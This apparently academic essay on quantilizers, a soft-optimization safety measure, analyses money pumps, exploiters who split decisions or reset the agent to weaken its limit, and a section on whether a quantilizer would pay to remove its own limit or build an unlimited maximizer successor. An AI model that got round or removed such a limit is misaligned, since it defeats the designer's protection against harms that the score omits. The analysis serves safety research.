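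Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, use fixed thresholds. They choose a target total, find the policy most likely to reach it, and adjust the target until the probability matches the desired quantile. These policies depend on the current state and the wealth accumulated so far. They consider replanning at every step debatable because the resulting sequence of decisions can lead to results that are worse in every respect, so they choose the resolute approach instead. They also mention a compromise, *sophisticated resolute choice*, which picks one policy at the start but gives some weight to how good it is when evaluated at later dates.

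The resolute standard can also be used to check approximate methods. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making under Risk* (2026) computes a candidate policy and the distribution of its total reward as seen from the start. It then looks for improvements by changing one action at a time and following the original policy afterwards.

Learning such a policy by trial and error is much harder than computing it in a known environment. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, proved a bound on how much an agent loses while it learns. The bound contains the factor

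(2/κ)^(H+1),

where H is the number of steps and κ, at most 1, measures how sharply the distribution jumps at the relevant quantile. The bound therefore at least doubles with each additional step, while comparable bounds for expected reward grow polynomially. They leave open whether a better bound is possible.

### Consistency from a different objective

Another way to make an agent keep to its plans is to change its objective instead of enlarging the state. *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior* (de Castro and Galvao, 2018) showed that replacing the expectation of discounted future utility with its quantile gives inconsistent preferences, because quantiles have no equivalent of the law of iterated expectations, by which an average of averages is the overall average. The paper instead defines the value of a plan recursively, as today's utility plus a discounted quantile of the plan's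 value tomorrow. An agent with these preferences keeps to its plans. *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* (de Castro, Galvao and Nunes, 2024) extended the model to problems where chance affects the next state, such as that of a worker who might lose a job.

An agent can keep to its plan even though the plan is poor by the original standard, the 70th percentile of its total score. In the game with a possible cancellation, an agent that works backwards at the 70th percentile values the gamble at 9 if the game goes ahead. Before it knows whether the game will go ahead, it has an even chance of 9 or 0, so the 70th percentile is again 9. The agent therefore plans to gamble, and does so. But it scores 9 only one time in four, so the 70th percentile of its total score is 0, when it could have been 5.

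A per-step quantilizer gets its consistency in the same way, by following through on nested cutoffs.

### Does a quantilizer have preferences that could conflict?

One could object that the concept of dynamic consistency doesn't really apply to quantilizers. Strotz's consumer prefers one plan on Monday and another on Tuesday, but a quantilizer's definition only gives the probability of each option and doesn't rank lotteries. On this view, its policy can depart from an earlier calculation without any preference having reversed.

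The objection is correct that the agent's scores never change. A double six is worth 12 both before and after the first roll. Strotz's consumer does change the weights on his future satisfactions, but his stock is fixed, so what remains on any date is the original amount minus what he has already consumed. The re-quantilizer instead gets a new allowance for optimization at every step, so its constraint changes.

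That constraint can still reverse a ranking. As the first section showed, a quantilizer gets the most expected proxy utility of any strategy that respects the 1/q limit, so one can read it as excluding lotteries over trajectories that exceed the limit and ranking the rest by expected utility. Before the first roll, this ranking excludes the complete policy that the re-quantilizer goes on to follow, because that policy makes a double six 10 times as likely. After the first roll, the same ranking applied to the second roll alone puts the fresh top quarter first. The behaviour is the same whether one calls this a change of preference or a change of policy.

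An observer can also detect the inconsistency without attributing preferences to the agent. This is hard with ordinary decision-makers. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) points out that nobody can observe a plan the decision-maker never carried out. A quantilizer with a known base distribution and a declared q is easier to check. In 50 dice games, an agent within its limit should average at most 5.6 double sixes, but the re-quantilizer averages about 14.

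The objection does have force, because the two cases differ in who is worse off. When Strotz's consumer abandons his plan, he does worse by the standard he held on Monday. The re-quantilizer averages 10.72 instead of 10.11 by its own score, so that score gives it no reason to regret the change or try to prevent it. The designer is worse off, because he wanted a limit on hidden costs that the score doesn't measure.

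## Can a step-wise soft optimizer be exploited?

In the dice game, the re-quantilizing agent exceeds the designer's limit but earns more points than it planned, so no one has exploited it. An outsider who understands how a soft optimizer chooses might still profit by offering trades that the agent sometimes accepts by chance, changing how many decisions it makes, or getting it to recalculate.

The best-known scheme of this kind in decision theory is the *money pump*, a series of trades that ends in a sure loss even though the agent accepts each one.

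### The dean's three contracts

*Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, opens with a professor in 1955 who can choose a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is small and the higher pay when it is large. So he prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. A dean lets him swap full for assistant, then assistant for associate, then associate for full, charging $20 each time. The professor ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

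Gustafsson finds this version unconvincing, because a professor who knew all three offers in advance would accept the first swap and refuse the second. Gustafsson counts a loss as evidence against someone's preferences only if they knew the whole scheme, since anyone can lose to a person who knows more. In his repaired version, the dean first offers to let the professor keep the full professorship for a fee. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer to swap it for the associate post, and if he refuses that, for the assistant post. The professor knows he would accept the last offer, so he would accept the associate post instead. His first choice is therefore between paying to stay a full professor and becoming an associate professor. He pays, although he could have kept the post for free by refusing all three offers.

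Neither version of the pump works on a quantilizer's ranking. The proxy utility gives each contract one number, so over a full cycle of swaps the gains and losses cancel, leaving only the fees. At least one swap must therefore lower the score. If the score is salary minus fees, the swap from assistant to associate lowers it, and the agent ranks refusing that swap above accepting it. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic pump covers only cyclic strict preferences, and that critics have disputed both of its inferences, from cyclic preferences to exploitation and from exploitation to irrationality.

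But a quantilizer doesn't always choose the option it ranks first, and its base policy may accept a cycle of swaps even if its score has no cycle. Suppose the base policy is a professor who accepts each swap 95% of the time, and a refusal ends the bargaining. A per-step quantilizer with q = 0.1 always accepts the first swap, which raises its salary. It ranks refusing first at the other two, but the cap that limits its harmful actions also limits its refusals. It can refuse at most ten times as often as the professor, who refuses 5% of the time, so it accepts each of these swaps half the time. It therefore completes the cycle 25% of the time, compared with 86% for the professor. With q at 0.05 or less, it never completes the cycle.

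### A hundred losing trades

Suppose someone offers an agent 100 trades, and the agent knows that each would lose it 1 unit. The base policy accepts each trade independently half the time.

At each trade, a per-step quantilizer with q = 0.8 ranks refusal above acceptance. Refusal has base probability 0.5, so the agent refuses with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and accepts with probability 0.375. Its total loss averages 37.5 units. A whole-trajectory quantilizer with q = 0.8 loses about 48 units on average, because the base policy's losses average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and discarding the worst fifth of trajectories lowers that average only slightly.

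| Agent | Average loss | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50 | 1 |
| Whole trajectory, q = 0.8 | 48.2 | 1.25 |
| Per-step, q = 0.8 | 37.5 | 4.9 billion |
| Whole trajectory, q = 0.01 | 36.7 | 100 |
| Fixed KL penalty, β = 1 | 26.9 | 3 × 10^16 |
| Whole trajectory, q = 0.8^100 | 19.1 | 4.9 billion |
| Per-step, q = ½ or less | 0 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Maximizer | 0 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

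Each kind of agent loses more at softer settings. The sensible choice is to refuse all 100 trades, but the base policy does so with probability only 2^(−100), so a whole-trajectory quantilizer can do so reliably only if q is at most 2^(−100). The per-step agent with q = 0.8 and the whole-trajectory agent with q = 0.8^100 have the same limit on how much they can raise a trajectory's probability above the base policy's. The per-step agent still loses nearly twice as much, because it spreads its selection evenly across the steps instead of concentrating it on the trajectories with the fewest losses.

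If the base policy accepts a losing trade with probability p, a per-step quantilizer accepts it only if p is above 1 − q, and then with probability (p − (1 − q))/q. An exploiter would therefore look for losing offers that people nearly always accept, such as a small charge added by a pre-ticked box.

These losses are also limited. On average, a whole-trajectory quantilizer that keeps to its plan gets at least as much proxy utility as the base policy, and so does a per-step quantilizer that correctly predicts its own later choices. If an exploiter's trades cause only losses that the proxy utility counts, the exploiter can't take more from either quantilizer, on average, than from the people it imitates. If those people refuse 99% of the trades, the base policy loses an average of 1 unit over the 100 trades, a whole-trajectory quantilizer with q = 0.8 loses about 0.6, and a per-step quantilizer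 loses nothing.

The whole-trajectory agent also does better if each person is consistent. Suppose half of people refuse every trade and half accept every trade. The base policy still loses 50 on average, but a whole-trajectory ½-quantilizer now loses nothing, because it always imitates someone who refuses.

Softness can even protect an agent. Gustafsson discusses an endless series of trades, each of which adds money. The agent can stop at any time and keep what it has, but if it never stops, it must return everything and pay extra. A maximizer that judges each trade by itself never stops. If the base policy accepts half the time, a per-step quantilizer with q = 0.8 that judges trades the same way stops after about 1.7 trades on average, while one with q = ½ never stops. Foresight solves the problem without softness. An agent that expected to accept every later trade would see the first one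 as a loss, so Gustafsson concludes that an agent can't be rationally required to accept them all.

### Who decides how many decisions there are

An outsider who controls how the agent's choices are divided can control how hard a per-step quantilizer optimizes, as the example of picking a number digit by digit showed. Suppose a seller offers a contract with a hidden cost. The agent's score ranks signing it first, and a person in the agent's place would sign it one time in a hundred. If the contract needs a single signature, a per-step 0.1-quantilizer signs it 10% of the time. Now suppose the seller splits it into two parts, and the person would sign the first part one time in ten and, having signed it, the second part one time in ten. The person still signs the whole contract one time in a hundred, but the agent signs it every time.

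Someone who profits from the agent's chance errors would instead combine decisions. A per-step ½-quantilizer refuses all 100 losing trades when they arrive one by one. But suppose the exploiter asks once, at the start, how many of the trades the agent will accept, and people's answers follow the same distribution as before. The agent then draws from the better half of those answers and accepts 46 trades on average. Combining decisions therefore makes the agent lose more by its own score, though it also reduces the agent's exposure to whatever the score leaves out.

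Listing one option many times within a single decision doesn't raise its total base probability if the base distribution describes what people do, because people don't become more likely to sign a contract when five copies lie on the table. It does if the designer used a uniform distribution over the listed options, since each copy then adds probability.

Whole-trajectory quantilizers avoid the problem with splitting, but a seller can still exploit them by repeating the same offer. If the seller presents the one-signature contract ten times, the person signs it at least once with probability 9.6%. All the trajectories in which the person signs then fit within the top tenth, so a whole-trajectory 0.1-quantilizer signs 96% of the time. A per-step 0.1-quantilizer signs 65% of the time. Neither agent breaks its guarantee, since signing is still at most ten times as likely as under the base policy.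 The seller has raised the base policy's own risk, which no choice of q prevents, though a base policy that starts refusing repeated offers would.

### When recalculating costs the agent

By Gustafsson's standard, an exploited agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Nobody has exploited the re-quantilizer in the dice game in this sense, because only the designer is worse off. But an outsider who wants more double sixes only needs to make the agent forget its first roll, for example by restarting it halfway.

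In other problems, the re-quantilizer loses by its own score too. Suppose a dealer gives 1 point to anyone who stays out of his back room. The base policy goes in half the time. Once inside, it buys a bargain worth 10 points one time in fifty, and otherwise buys something that loses it 10 points. The best tenth of trajectories, by base probability, is made up of the 1% that end in the bargain and 9% that stay out. A whole-trajectory 0.1-quantilizer therefore goes in one time in ten, always buys the bargain when it does, and averages 1.9 points.

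A re-quantilizer also goes in one time in ten, with the same plan. Once inside, it computes a new top tenth, which includes many of the bad purchases because the bargain makes up only 2% of the base probability. It therefore gets the bargain only one time in five and averages −6 in the room. Its overall average is 0.3 points, compared with 1 if it always stayed out. A per-step quantilizer that predicted its own behaviour would never go in.

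The re-quantilizer can do worse than its base policy. If the room instead contains a prize of 1,000 points that the base policy picks one time in 200, and everything else in it is worth nothing, the base policy averages 3.0 points and the re-quantilizer averages 2.2. The limit on losses described above doesn't apply to an agent that keeps replacing its plan.

The sophisticated quantilizer that respects the limit on each pair foresees its later choices but can't commit to a plan, so it averages only 9.17 in the dice game. The resolute agent's plan averages 10.11, so the quantilizer would gain by paying someone up to 0.94 points to hold it to that plan, provided that the purchase didn't itself count against its limit. In the 100 separate games with q = 0.1, being held to the resolute plan would be worth 15.8 standard deviations. This comes close to a genuine money pump, because an agent that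 could keep to its plan would get the same gain without paying.

One might object that the plan was never available to the sophisticated agent, because the agent couldn't make its later self follow it. Gustafsson considers this objection for cyclic preferences and replies that the agent's own preferences made the plan unavailable. The same reply works here, because the agent's own habit of renewing its limit made the plan unavailable.

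### Would it pay to remove its own limit?

In the dice game, a whole-trajectory ¼-quantilizer averages 10.11 points. Without its limit it would average 12, so removing the limit would gain it up to 1.89 points by its own score. If a double six has a hidden cost of 36, removing the limit would also raise the designer's expected cost from 4 to 36.

A maximizer of the same score would accept any price below 1.89. The quantilizer also ranks the purchase highly, but how often it buys depends on the base distribution. If people in its place would buy one time in a thousand, it buys at most four times in a thousand. MIRI described this same protection as an advantage over using a maximizer.

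The protection is weak if the base distribution gives substantial probability to actions that remove or bypass the agent's cutoff. Suppose a person in the agent's place would write a program to play the game, and would make it a quantilizer half the time and a maximizer half the time. The maximizer scores higher, so a ½-quantilizer always builds the maximizer, and its score gives it no reason to prefer a successor with a limit. People have no such cutoff themselves, so a base distribution of human actions probably contains few direct attempts to change one. But it does contain hiring people, writing programs and giving instructions, and some of these could have the same effect.

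### Do such losses push an agent towards maximizing?

Hammond argues that an agent that ignores its past and keeps to its plans must maximize expected utility. Gustafsson adds a money pump, a series of trades that leads to a sure loss, against people who depart from expected utility by changing their ranking of two options when both carry the same chance of a third result.

In the game that the organizer may cancel, a player who judges by the mean of the best half of outcomes holds a ticket for a sure 5 points if the game goes ahead, which happens half the time. Once the game is on, she would swap the 5 for an even chance of 0 or 9. Before she knows whether it will go ahead, she values the ticket at 5 but the ticket with the later swap at 4.5. The organizer offers to rule out the swap for a fee of 0.3. She pays, because the ticket is still worth 4.7 to her after the fee, which is more than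 4.5. If she had refused the fee and then refused the swap, she would have been 0.3 points better off whether or not the game went ahead.

*Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* reports a broader result by Stuart Armstrong. He showed that an agent is immune to a generalized money pump exactly when it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for maximizing expected utility, apart from continuity. If such losses matter to an agent, or to whoever maintains it, they create pressure to remove the features that cause them. For example, an operator who sees an agent lose 37.5 units on 100 bad trades can stop the losses by lowering q to ½, where the per-step agent plays this game exactly as a maximizer would.

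The opposing case begins with an assumption that Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*, which says that how reasonable an option is depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that an agent that has a memory and can foresee a money pump has no reason to accept this assumption. Such an agent can choose something it likes less at one step to end up with something it likes more.

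*There are no coherence theorems* makes a wider criticism of AI safety arguments. These arguments often cite theorems as showing that any agent other than an expected utility maximizer will follow a strategy that is worse than an alternative in some respect and better in none. The essay finds that none of the theorems shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows which preferences can be represented by expected utility, but doesn't address losses. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent can rank all its options consistently. Money-pump arguments reach the conclusion only with added assumptions, which may be false of advanced AI systems.

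The essay's main example is an agent with a gap in its preferences. It has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. Such an agent might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The essay proves that an agent with consistent strict preferences and knowledge of the offers ahead can always follow this rule without acting against a preference.

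That rule doesn't protect a quantilizer, which has no preference gaps because its score ranks every pair of options. At q = 0.8, the agent accepts trades that its score ranks last. After one losing trade, both options in the next trade are worse than what it gave up, so neither is allowed under the rule. Like an agent that follows the rule, a whole-trajectory quantilizer that tracks the fraction left uses its memory of parts of the tree it can no longer reach, which lets it keep its plan in the dealer's back room.

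Gustafsson argues that relying on a plan in this way doesn't work. If people follow a plan while preferring to deviate, they choose against everything they now care about. If they change their preferences to match the plan, they concede that the original preferences were at fault. If adopting the plan makes deviation impossible, it is an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and someone could charge for it. And if they care about having made the plan, he sees no reason why having made it should matter once the original reasons for it are gone.

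These objections are much weaker against a program. A designer can store the cutoff before the agent starts, so the agent never faces an offer to buy commitment. The reason for the plan also still applies at the second roll because the risk already taken counts, as in Machina's defence.

The deeper disagreement is about whether the score includes everything that matters. Gustafsson's arguments assume that the description of each outcome captures everything the agent cares about, whereas designers use quantilizers because they believe the score leaves something out. It may then be reasonable to lose 37.5 units in order to limit harms that the score omits, and a proof that the agent could have scored higher doesn't show that it should have. This reply is convincing only if the limit holds. The per-step agent with q = 0.8 loses 37.5 units and can still make a harmful sequence 4.9 billion times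 as likely, so it accepts the loss without getting the protection, unless the harms simply add up from one trade to the next.

### Defences and their costs

A designer who wants no trajectory to become more than 1.25 times as likely can enforce this in several ways. On the 100 losing trades, they cost almost as much as doing nothing:

| Defence | Average loss |
|---|---|
| One draw per episode, followed to the end | 48.2 |
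| Running account of the total ratio, planned in advance | 48.2 |
| Running account, used up as early as possible | 49.7 |
| A smaller limit at every step (q = 0.8^(1/100), about 0.998) | 49.9 |
| Imitating the base policy | 50 |

A **running account** records the fraction the agent has left to use. Splitting a decision into parts doesn't help an exploiter, because the fractions used by the parts multiply to the same total. The agent has to know the base probability of everything it does and keep the record safe, since anyone who can reset the record gives it a new allowance. It must also plan how to use the allowance. Suppose an agent with q = ½ first chooses between two buttons that people press equally often, one of which is worth 0.01 more. If it always presses the better one, it uses its whole allowance. If it is then offered a trade that loses 1,000, it can only do what the base policy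 does, and if that accepts half the time, the agent loses 500 on average. If it had chosen between the buttons as people do, it could have refused the trade every time. An exploiter can therefore send low-stakes decoys first, and the agent can resist only if it expects something worse to follow.

**A smaller limit at every step** needs no record and no planning, but an outsider can defeat it by adding steps. At 200 steps, the fraction in the table allows a density ratio of about 1.56 instead of 1.25.

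**A single draw per episode** is immune to splitting, decoys and recalculation, because the agent makes its only random choice at the start, among complete policies. The designer has to sample and test many policies, as described earlier, and decide what counts as an episode. If each of the 100 trades is its own episode, drawing once per episode is the same as quantilizing each step, and the total ratio is again 4.9 billion. An exploiter who can end a session and open a new one then has the same power as one who can split decisions.

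A fixed KL penalty also removes the incentive to split or combine decisions. With β = 1, the agent accepts 26.9 trades on average whether they are offered one by one or as a single question. But the penalty gives only weak protection against rare disasters.

Another remedy for the losing trades is to exempt refusal from the limit, since the guarantee on hidden costs needs a limit only on options that might have such a cost. If the designer knows that refusing a trade is harmless, the agent can refuse any number of trades without changing the bound on expected cost. It then loses nothing on the 100 trades, and each acceptance is still at most 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. Refusing must also leave later choices unchanged, or the agent may reach costly states more often than the base policy does. Refusing a stranger's bad offer meets this condition, but letting an insurance policy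 lapse or ignoring a warning does not.
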